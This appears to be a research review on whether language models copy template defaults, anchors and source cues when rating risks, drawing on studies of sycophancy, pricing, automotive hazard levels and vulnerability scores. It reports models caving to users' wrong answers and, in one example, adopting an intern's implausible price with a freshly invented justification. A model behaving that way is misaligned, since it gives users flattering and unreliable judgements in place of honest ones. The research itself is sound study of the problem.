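The rule assumes the two estimates have independent errors, which is doubtful if last year's score came from the same system description the assessor is reading now. In that case, combining them counts the same evidence twice. The rule also requires the assessor to know how uncertain both numbers are, and few risk forms have a field for that.

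### Do models weigh sources or just agree?

If models handled defaults in this way, a supplied value would influence them more when its source was more reliable. Research on sycophancy has long suggested a less favourable explanation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) recount that early systematic studies, including Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023), traced the behaviour to training. Both people and the programs that developers use to predict people's ratings gave higher scores to responses that agreed with the user, so training rewarded models for agreeing even with users who were wrong.

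Shapira and colleagues argue that this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. They tested four recent models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave each model multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly, but added a sentence attributing a wrong answer to the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook or some other source. Models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

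The researchers also told models that only an independent grader would see their answers. The user's false claim still influenced the answers about as much as when the user would see them, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user. But models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or stranger. This suggests that a score on a risk form might carry some extra weight just because the person making the request entered it.

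Models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers. In a further test, half the questions were ones that the model had first answered wrongly and the added sentence answered correctly. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a reliable source's position 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 would probably copy fewer bad defaults than Sonnet 5, but it would also ignore more good ones. Neither model favored the reliable source over the user by as much as it should under the second view.

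The two kinds of deference also seem to depend on some of the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing them using only examples of sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Their scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. Training a model to stand up to users could therefore make it worse at using an informative default.

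In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate inference from agreement with the user on questions without a clear answer, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. A model estimated a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion in the user's own voice. The shift from the first estimate to the second could be a response to information. Any extra shift in the third is sycophancy, because only the speaker has changed.

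For GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, most of the shift came from the opinion, regardless of who held it. An estimate that started at 50% would rise to about 58% with a third party's opinion and 60% with the user's. Claude Haiku 4.5 would end at about 54% with the user's opinion, and roughly half of that shift came from the opinion being the user's. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, while the user's would raise the estimate from 50% to about 76%. These percentages are converted from the average shifts in log odds that Atwell and colleagues report.

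The same study gives a reason to doubt that the models were reasoning well even when they responded to information. Atwell and colleagues asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They then used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to calculate the probability each model should have given after seeing the evidence. When the prompt contained no outside opinion, the models' stated probabilities typically missed the calculated ones by 20 to 45 percentage points. Agreeing with the user made the error larger when a model had already adjusted its probability too much, and often smaller when it had adjusted too little. A default value in a template could likewise make a rating more accurate by accident.

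A model can also recognise the more reliable source without relying on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models reports from two sources that contradicted each other. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The source with the better record is more likely to be right, so a model that used the records would switch sides every time, a change of 100 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol did that. Claude Opus 4.7 changed by 33 points, GPT-5.4 by 6.3, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, by 0. Yet when asked directly, all four identified the source with the better record at least 98% of the time. A model might therefore explain correctly that a default is only a placeholder and still give it the wrong weight.

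Labels that have no bearing on quality can also influence models' judgements. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested this with answers that were uninformative on average, and found that they shifted models' judgements much more when the prompt credited them to human experts than to friends or other language models. A column headed "expert rating" could have the same effect on a risk form, regardless of who filled it in.

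Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, found a more troubling case. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on political, social and health topics. Each model rated every statement under ten descriptions of its author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. It fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China", and it fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle.

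The statement's wording was identical under both names, so its argument was equally sound. The model used the source as a cue to what the author ought to think, which is unrelated to reliability. These are older models and the topics are unusually political, but risk forms also name vendors, contractors and countries of origin, which could have a similar effect.

### A suggested price from an intern or a consultant

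Of these experiments, *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, 2026) reports the one closest to a real risk form. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini received a description of a new T-shirt, including its costs and its competitors' prices. Each model had to return a price, a confidence score and a short justification in a fixed format. Like a likelihood score, the price was a judgement about a described case with no single right answer. When no price was suggested, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

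In other runs, the prompt included one more sentence, which said that somebody had suggested a particular price. The table gives the average shift towards the suggestion as a share of the distance between the model's usual price and the suggested one. This share corresponds to the weight on the default in the precision example.

| Who suggested the price | Claude, $52 | Claude, $78 | GPT, $47 | GPT, $70 |
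|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intern | 23% | 36% | 7% | 88% |
| Another language model | 31% | 32% | 40% | 88% |
| The user's manager | 47% | 47% | 67% | 87% |
| "A previous analysis" | 56% | 60% | 62% | 94% |
| McKinsey, a consulting firm | 68% | 59% | 76% | 85% |

Claude's figures look much like weighting by credibility, as do GPT's for the lower price. But GPT moved most of the way to the higher price no matter who had suggested it, which looks more like plain anchoring. "A previous analysis" influenced Claude almost as much as McKinsey did, and sometimes more. The phrase includes no author, method or date, and it could easily describe an old score in a risk register.

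The effect of the source also depended on how close the suggestion was to the model's own answer. Claude's usual median price was $65. It gave exactly that price in 33% of runs with no suggestion, 68% when McKinsey suggested it, and 24% when an intern did, so the net pull was 0.35 for McKinsey and −0.09 for the intern. GPT's average price rose by about $6 when an intern suggested GPT's own median of $58, and that rise is hard to defend as a use of evidence.

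Both models gave little weight to implausible prices. A suggested price of $10, below the cost of making the shirt, moved Claude's answer by less than $2, and a suggested price of $1,000 moved it by about a dollar at most. GPT's answers moved more, by about $3 to $9. The second view predicts this discounting, because a value far outside the plausible range is more likely to be a mistake.

This view also predicts that a model with less information will give more weight to the suggestion. Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeated the experiment with vaguer cost figures. For the lower suggested price, the average weight rose from 45% to 65% for GPT, but only from 46% to 52% for Claude. For the higher price, it changed little for either model. This is a weak test, because the prices the models gave without a suggestion varied about as much with the vague description as with the full one.

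The results changed when the suggestion came after the model had answered. The researchers asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then gave the suggested price and its source. After this one message, Claude switched to exactly $52 in 99.6% of conversations and to $100 in 64%, though it had almost never adopted $100 when that price was in the original prompt. GPT switched less often, to $47 in 26% of conversations and to $90 in fewer than 1%. The source still made a large difference, with GPT adopting $47 in 63% of conversations when the suggestion came from McKinsey and in 4% when it came from an intern.

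A question like "Are you sure?" might be slight evidence that the first answer was wrong, but repeating the question adds no further evidence. The description placed the shirt in a category that sold for $40 to $95, yet Claude adopted a price of $160 in 13% of conversations after one challenge and in 83% after up to five. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to that price and wrote a new justification that classed the shirt as a luxury good. A reviewer who saw only the final answer would find it confident and well argued.

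The experiment suggests that the same model can weigh a number fairly sensibly in one prompt and simply adopt it in another. A risk assessment in which a manager sends rows back with a query and a preferred score would resemble the second prompt. However, both models are among their makers' smaller ones, and the prices were suggested in sentences rather than entered in prefilled fields.

### When the template does not give the source

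The case for keeping defaults depends on knowing what each one represents, but templates seldom label a value as a base rate, a recommendation or a placeholder. In the precision example, the right rating was either 4.6 or 7, depending on a fact missing from the form.

One reply is that this is the form's fault, not the reasoner's. A reasoner who doesn't know where a value came from can still weigh the possible sources by their probability. Suppose the assessor initially thinks the 4 is equally likely to be a base rate or a placeholder, and that a placeholder could be any whole number from 1 to 10. A base rate would usually lie closer to the assessor's own 7, so the 4 is slightly more likely to be a placeholder. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is a base rate is about 42%. The best rating would be 4.6 if the 4 is a base rate and 7 if it is a placeholder, so the best overall rating is 0.42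 × 4.6 + 0.58 × 7, or about 6.0. A default of 1 would have only about a 5% chance of being a base rate and would lower the rating only from 7 to 6.8.

A rating of 6.0 is wrong whichever kind of value the 4 is, but it is the best anyone could do with that form. This reply implies that the remedy is to label the value, and Zhang and colleagues provide some support for that. When they restated the facts about each source in plain prose just before the model chose, without adding evidence, the effect of swapping the sources' records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. The effect reached about 65 points in both models when they set out the same facts as an organised record and added a general rule for weighing evidence. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it never rose above 0.6 points.

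The reply therefore works for some models but not others. It also doesn't excuse a model that has the label and ignores it. AegisShield's prompt presented its login scores as an example of the output format, so if GPT-4o did carry them into the drone assessment, the model was at fault as well as the form. Claude and GPT gave weight to "a previous analysis", which raises a similar doubt, because a careful reasoner would have discounted a source it knew nothing about.

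Even with a perfect label, the right weight for a default also depends on how good the model's own rating is. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied nine models and found that the same source could help a model where it was weak and harm it where it was strong. This was true of sources across nearly the whole range of reliability, so no rule based on the source alone was best for any of the models. For a source that was right 80% of the time and whose errors were near misses, always consulting it was a better fixed rule than never consulting it. Always consulting it lost at most about 10 percentage points of accuracy compared with the ideal policy, while never consulting it lost 18 to 35. Someone writing a template can record where a default came from, but usually doesn't know how well the model filling in the form can judge the risk without it.

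## Third view: the weakness is risk judgement, not the template

The third view is that models rate risks badly even on a blank form. Researchers have tested this by giving models real cases and comparing the models' ratings with experts' ratings. One large test comes from the car industry, where a standard turns three ratings into a single safety level.

### How a car hazard gets its safety level

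ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it ask what would happen if a function failed in a particular driving situation. They rate each such event on three scales:

- Severity is how badly the event could injure people, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure is how likely the driving situation is, from E0 (extremely unlikely) to E4 (highly likely).
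- Controllability is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The levels run from A to D, and D brings the strictest requirements. Below A is QM, for "quality management", which means that the hazard needs no special safety measures. As long as none of the ratings is zero, the table gives the same result as adding them up:

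S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM

If an event is rated S3, E4 and C1, the ratings add up to 8 and its level is B. If the form came with controllability prefilled as C3 and nobody changed it, the sum would be 10 and the level D. Leaving a default that is too low could remove the safety requirements altogether.

### SAFARI: 3,000 hazards from industry

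*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all concerning one fault, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. The cases differ in the road, the weather, the visibility, the speeds and the other people nearby. Certified safety engineers had rated them in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The reviewers seem to have checked existing ratings, so the 90% may overstate how often two engineers would agree if they rated the cases from scratch.

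The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases. Each prompt included three solved cases, retrieved from a separate set of 1,600, and a short description of the answer format. The main score was macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the cases with that label it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

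Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 on the safety level, 0.261, and gave the right level in 41.5% of cases. Controllability was the hardest of the three ratings, with a best score of 0.216, compared with 0.318 for exposure and 0.514 for severity.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program for comparison. It rates severity as S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise by the difference in speed between the vehicles. Exposure starts at E4 on roads and E3 in car parks, and drops by one level in bad weather or poor visibility. Controllability is C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is too close, and C0 otherwise. These rules scored 0.171 on the safety level, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability they beat 13 of the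 18, although they never give a C1 or a C3.

In half of those combinations, the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. This made the most dangerous kind of error much more common. Among hazards that the engineers had placed at level A, B or C, the share that models rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, and for level C, the highest in the data, from 10.8% to 39.2%. Accuracy can improve even as a model misses more real hazards, because QM is a very common label in the data and a model that answers QM more often will be right more often. When Qwen3.5-122B reasoned in writing, its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, the best figure in the study.

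The three examples were the same under both kinds of prompt, so they cannot explain the rise on their own. They may still have contributed, if a model stays close to the expert ratings in the examples when it answers at once but departs from them when it reasons at length. In that case the models would have been ignoring good evidence, which is the mistake described in the second view. The study had no prompts without examples, so its results cannot show whether this happened.

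In one error, a single rating changed the result. A car is slowing down at 40 km/h near a junction, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C1, the last because the driver has room to react. The model gave the same severity and exposure but rated controllability C3, which raised the level from B to D. In another case, the engineers described a downhill road with a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote "straight urban road" and left out the distance, so its description would have fitted many other cases equally well.

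### Ratings on a form with no examples

Prompts that contain no examples or earlier scores test the third view more cleanly. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) used some prompts of this kind in *Narratives Mislead*. They asked eight models to score 240 software vulnerability reports, submitted by outside researchers for rewards, on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The correct answer was the score that the researcher and the vendor had agreed on. Without an example, the best model, GPT-4o, put 49.6% of the reports in the right severity band. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%.

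Most of the errors were overestimates. With or without an example, every model scored at least 45% of the reports too high. Feng and colleagues studied the models' explanations for four reports and found that the models often treated possible harm as proven harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker might then plant login keys. The agreed rating for loss of confidentiality was "none" because nothing in the report showed that any data would leak, but every model that gave a usable rating answered "high".

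The models also tended to assume the worst when information was missing. The researchers point out that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires some reason to think that no worse attack exists, and reports rarely give such a reason. The form may have contributed, because it required a score even when information was missing. When the researchers let two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, mark a rating as undetermined, both used that option on all three reports about software libraries.

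Most of the eight models are old, but the problem has not disappeared. A fourth report described an app that let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could use this to take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored it 6.1. It is hard to say how wrong this was, because the vendor and the researcher had agreed on 8.1, while the US government's vulnerability database gives 3.5. The two published scores differed on three of the four reports, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible ratings.

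Small models also did badly at sorting threats into the six STRIDE categories. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave eight open models six threats to 5G mobile networks. A threat can belong to several categories, so each model made 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer was "yes" for 14 of them. Answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.56. When the models were given no examples and produced their single most likely answer, none of the 13 set-ups reached 0.56 after a penalty for unusable answers. The best result with examples was 0.69. Extra training on telecoms or security texts did not reliably help, and no model replied that it could not tell. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and six threats is a very small test.

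### Reports that could describe any system

Another complaint is that model-written assessments are generic. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, built an assistant for assessing self-driving forestry machines. It ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and could look up passages in 33 documents. Twelve safety and security experts tried the assistant and judged a complete risk assessment it had generated.

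None of the 12 experts considered the assessment trustworthy. Eight found parts of it inaccurate, nine said information was missing, and five found parts too generic. The scores for damage and risk seemed arbitrary, and the reasons for them were often missing or made no sense. The list of things to protect included entries such as "Hardware Vehicle" but left out machine-specific functions such as navigation. One expert thought a generic list could be useful, because specialists may overlook the obvious. Ten of the 12 said they would use the tool in their work, and nine liked the idea of having it criticise an assessment a person had already written.

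The experts' verdict fits the third view, but the assistant had 33 documents to draw on. One was a finished risk assessment for a railway system, which Gültekin and colleagues had included as an example. Others were general standards that apply to many kinds of machine. The generic content could have come from those documents, from a weak model, or from both.

*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in a system built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The system reads a plan for hazardous work, finds related incidents among 65,107 safety documents, and writes a report on what could go wrong. GPT-4 scored 20 of these reports from 1 to 5. The average was 5.0 for accuracy and 4.0 for clarity and usefulness, but only 3.0 for completeness and specificity. Das and colleagues say the reports covered the major hazards but missed some specific to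 a facility.

This is weaker evidence than the forestry study because a model marked the reports. All five averages are whole numbers, which suggests that GPT-4 gave nearly every report the same marks. If so, the marks are a poor measure of how good any one report was.

### Where models estimate risk well

Some results count against the idea that models are simply bad at judging risk. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked models to play panels of five experts and estimate an AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. The estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates, and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

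The task resembles filling in one row of a register when the other rows already have scores. In another version, the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, which left the models with little information beyond the other rows. On two of the three sets of tasks, the correlation then fell to −0.22 and −0.40. A model that gave the average of the visible rows would also get a negative correlation, because leaving out a high rate lowers the average of the rest. When the researchers showed which agent was being rated, the models' estimates moved away from the neighbouring numbers and towards the right answer.

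These models' training data may have included a good deal of public information about the agents, which would not be true of a company's private system. When nobody can measure a risk, the models' estimates can only be compared with those of human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes this comparison for a ransomware scenario. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The experts' estimates implied that risk rises steadily as AI systems become able to do harder tasks, but the models' estimates did not always show this steady rise.

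These results may differ from SAFARI's because the tasks require different kinds of answers. A success rate has the same meaning everywhere, but the meanings of C1 and C2 depend on ISO 26262 and how its users interpret them. A model could understand a hazard well and still not know where engineers set the boundary between one class and the next. If so, clear scale labels and well-chosen examples might help more than a blank form.

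### Poor judgement or copied examples?

The main objection to the third view is that few of these prompts were really blank and the researchers never changed the values in them. A clear example is *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026), in which open models rated 486 records of cyber threats as high, medium or low. Experts had rated 68% of the records low, but the models often answered "high" or "medium". The best macro-F1 was 0.313, barely above the 0.271 for answering "low" every time.

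Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models too cautious. However, their prompt included a sample answer, labelled "high", to show the format. The smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, got 9.5% of the records right, with a macro-F1 of 0.059. A program that always answered "high" would get 9.7% right, with the same macro-F1. The model may have copied the sample's label, or it may have overestimated the risk in almost every record. Nobody reran the test with "low" in the sample to help tell these explanations apart.

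The same study contains evidence for the third view. The researchers trained some of the models further on 333 rated records, using the same instructions. Llama-3.3-70B's macro-F1 rose from 0.267 to 0.574, so better knowledge of the task removed much of the error while the template stayed the same. But the training may also have taught the model to ignore the sample.

Three studies did compare prompts with and without examples. Two are the tests of CVSS scores and STRIDE categories, and the third is *ROBoto2* (2025), which concerns a form that medical reviewers use to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results.

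| Study | Examples added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | One annotated vulnerability report | GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 44.6%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 13.3% to 36.3% |
| Pourhanifeh and colleagues | Four threats with their categories | Llama-3-8B ticked 23 boxes instead of 12 |
| *ROBoto2* | One for each possible answer | No substantial difference |

Mistral-7B improved mainly because the example stopped it from giving unusable answers. But the small models in that study occasionally scored the example instead of the report they were supposed to assess. On a risk form, the same mistake would produce a score for the wrong system.

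In the STRIDE test, Llama-3-8B's correct ticks rose from 6 to 12, and its wrong ones from 6 to 11. All four examples were marked as information disclosure, three as denial of service and none as repudiation. The model might have learned from the examples that a threat can have several categories, or it might have copied the most common marks. One of the six test threats was also the same type of attack as one of the examples, an attack that forces a connection to use weaker security, so a model could have answered it by reusing that example's categories.

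### No direct experiment so far

No published experiment, at least among research preprints on language models, appears to have changed the default values or example ratings in a real threat model, audit or risk register and measured the effect on the finished assessment. The three studies in the table come closest, but they added or removed whole examples, which changes the explanation of the format as well as the values. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests the effect of earlier scores under controlled conditions, but on models that judge content rather than risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists four checks on models' risk estimates, including whether they respond sensibly to a more capable attacker or a better defence, but none of the checks changes a baseline value given in the question.

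Uniform or generic ratings in these studies could therefore come from weak judgement, from the examples, or from both. The two causes may also strengthen each other, because a model that is poor at judging how controllable a hazard is has little basis for changing a prefilled C3. For invented quantities, gpt-oss-120B roughly repeated the anchor. If models do the same with unfamiliar risks, SAFARI's poor results are a reason to worry more about defaults.

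The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. For the threat records, researchers would only need to change "high" to "low" in the sample answer and rerun the same 486 records. For SAFARI, they could rate the same 1,000 cases three times, once with no examples, once with the three examples' ratings raised by one step, and once with them lowered by one step. The errors in the run without examples would measure the model's own judgement, and the difference between the other two runs would measure how much it copies from the examples.

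## Do current models still move towards irrelevant numbers?

When a model is shown a number that plainly has nothing to do with the question, the first view predicts that its answer will shift towards the number anyway, and the second predicts that a sensible model will ignore it. Most tests show a model a random number and then ask it for a fact. The answers of older and smaller models often shift towards the number, while those of some recent models barely change. But recent models can also recall more of the facts, which may be why their answers shift less. No model can recall the right score for a risk that nobody has assessed, so these results may not apply to risk assessments.

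### Fjords and slot machines

Some early tests of language models used hints that a sensible reader might believe. In 2024, Lou and Sun found that GPT models' answers moved towards hints in the prompt, but Huang and colleagues report that those hints were facts and expert opinions. Some of the movement could therefore have been ordinary use of evidence.

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions, to test two kinds of anchor separately. Sixty questions begin with a comparison, like the one about Norway's fjords. The other forty begin with an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then ask for something like a pelican's weight in kilograms. A model might take the figure of 2,500 fjords as a hint about the true number. The slot machine result gives no information about a pelican's weight, so a shift towards 114 is a mistake even if using the fjord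 figure is not.

The researchers usually asked each question 100 times in each condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For the slot-machine questions, they compared answers with and without the number:

relative error = average of |answer with the number − answer without it| ÷ answer without it

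A slot-machine question counted as anchored if the relative error was above 0.2 and the difference was significant. The table shows five of the eleven models.

| Model | Average anchoring index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
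| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Across all eleven models, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to about 61%, and the smallest models were anchored most often. Every model in the table changed its answers less often when the number came from a slot machine than when it came from a comparison. People are also influenced less by random numbers. The second view predicts this difference, but it also predicts that the slot machine should have no effect.

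Even the small effects of the slot machine may be overstated. The relative error ignores direction, so if a model gave a pelican's weight as 10 kg without an anchor and 7 kg after the anchor "114", the error would be 0.3 even though the answer had moved away from the anchor. Ordinary variation between runs also raises the error. Huang and colleagues similarly took the absolute value of the anchoring index, so a question on which a model's answer moved away from the anchor raises the average instead of lowering it.

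Smaller studies also found that the effect depends on the model. In a pricing scenario, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, while the other models gave the same answers whatever the anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured the probabilities that six open models assigned to possible answers. These mostly shifted towards the anchor, by amounts that varied a lot between models. Probabilities are a more sensitive measure than answers, because an anchor can make a wrong answer more likely without making it the most likely one. On a risk form, such a shift would change the score only in some runs.

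### What happens when the model knows the answer

Knowing the answer protects a model from an anchor, so questions it can already answer make an uninformative test. This problem comes up in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, the study that labels the same anchors as random or reliable. Its author, An-Sheng Jhang, published a plan in October 2026 before collecting the main data. The study covered six set-ups: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting.

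Each set-up received 3,218 prompts, each in a separate conversation, for five experiments on anchoring, hindsight, base rates, combined events and defaults. Half the prompts asked for a single answer, and the rest asked for five estimates with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average.

The anchoring experiment had 50 questions. Thirty came from SynAnchors, after Jhang had rejected 24 of its 60 comparison questions, mostly because they concerned preferences or bargaining and had no factual answer. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. For a true value of 600, the anchors would be 900 and 400. Jhang's logarithmic version of the anchoring index compares ratios instead of differences:

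log anchoring index = ln(answer after high anchor ÷ answer after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

If a model answered 660 after the high anchor and 600 after the low one, the index would be ln(1.1)/ln(2.25), or about 0.12.

When the numbers were random and the models gave a single answer, Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95. Its answers after the high number were typically about 2.15 times its answers after the low one, while the high number itself was 2.25 times the low one. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.04, which means its answers differed by about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. Asking for five estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

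These results seem to show that stronger models have largely lost the bias, at least for random numbers, but a model can also have a low index because it can recall the answer. A model that can recall a true value of 600 will answer 600 after both anchors and have an index of 0, even if it anchors strongly when it is unsure. In a trial run with ten other questions, GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini set-ups could recall so many of the true values that Jhang dropped their anchoring results from the planned significance tests.

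The difference between the indices for the reliable and random sources has the same weakness. It is 0 for a model that knows the answer and ignores both numbers, and also for a model that follows both completely. The first model's 0 shouldn't count against the second view, because a reasoner who knows the answer has no use for a source that is off by a factor of 1.5.

The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b are better evidence because both models passed the check for known answers. Random numbers had no significant effect on either model in the planned tests. Jhang warns that this does not show the effect is absent, and the average over 50 questions could still include some familiar ones. Borjigin and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in their benchmark, AnchorBench. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and presents them in several ways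 within the prompt.

### Why risk ratings may be more exposed

An average index can hide a strong effect on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a model recalls the answers to 45 of 50 questions, with an index of 0 on those, and has an index of 0.5 on the other five. Its average index is 5 × 0.5/50, or 0.05, which looks negligible. On a risk form, the model has no answer to recall for any row, so the relevant figure might be closer to 0.5. The gap can be even larger, as it was for gpt-oss-120b between general knowledge and invented quantities.

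A model's confidence may matter more than its knowledge in resisting an anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman (2026), which found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while less confident models moved even when they were accurate. If risk ratings work the same way, a model that is certain of a bad rating will keep it whatever the template contains. As the third view holds, that model would do well on a swapped-default test despite being a poor assessor, and it would look better than a less confident model with better judgement.

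On the second view, some of this movement may be reasonable when the number is informative. But a model should give no weight to the output of a slot machine, however unsure it is of its answer, so following that output when in doubt is still a mistake, even if it shows up only some of the time.

A risk form differs from a question about an invented quantity because it comes with a description of the system. A pilot in Jhang's study is closer to a risk form, since the model had to work out a percentage from figures in the prompt. When GPT-4o mini answered on a scale from 0 to 100, its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher after an irrelevant high number than after an irrelevant low one. The gap was 0.9 points when it answered on a scale from 0 to 13 and Jhang converted the results to percentages. The pilot had only four problems per condition and GPT-4o mini is an old model, but the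 results suggest that evidence in the prompt can keep the effect small.

However, models can copy fewer numbers on a shorter scale and still give less accurate answers. In a larger follow-up without irrelevant anchors, four models repeated one of the problem's own percentages in 31% of their answers on the 100-point scale and in under 1% on the 13-point scale. But their average error was almost 7 percentage points higher on the 13-point scale.

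*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) includes the experiment most like filling in a risk form, apart from tests in which a model grades an answer after seeing an earlier score, as in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. It uses descriptions of management decisions from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). The model estimates a quantity in the described situation by choosing one of 11 options on a percentage scale. In the anchored version, it must first compare the quantity with a stated number. As on a risk form, there is no fact to recall, the scale is short, and the model has to answer.

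Kraishan measured how far the number moved the answer as a share of the whole scale:

bias score = (average option with the number − average option without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

Scores are signed so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction that people show. All seven models had positive scores for anchoring. The average was 0.163, which is 1.6 steps on the 11-option scale, or about 16 percentage points. Scores ranged from 0.11 for the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. The same shift on a likelihood scale from 1 to 5 would be about two-thirds of a point. With an impact of 4, that would change the exposure by about 2.6.

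These effects are larger than those Jhang found in the stronger models, but the number was also less clearly irrelevant. In the benchmark's basic design, the model isn't told that the number is arbitrary, so it could take the number as a clue, as some of the doctors in Iowa may have done. Kraishan counts the whole shift as bias, but a supporter of the second view would not. The result also comes from just five anchoring questions and from models released in 2025 or earlier. A fairer test would combine the two designs by using described cases and telling the model that the number came from a random generator.

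### Does more reasoning help?

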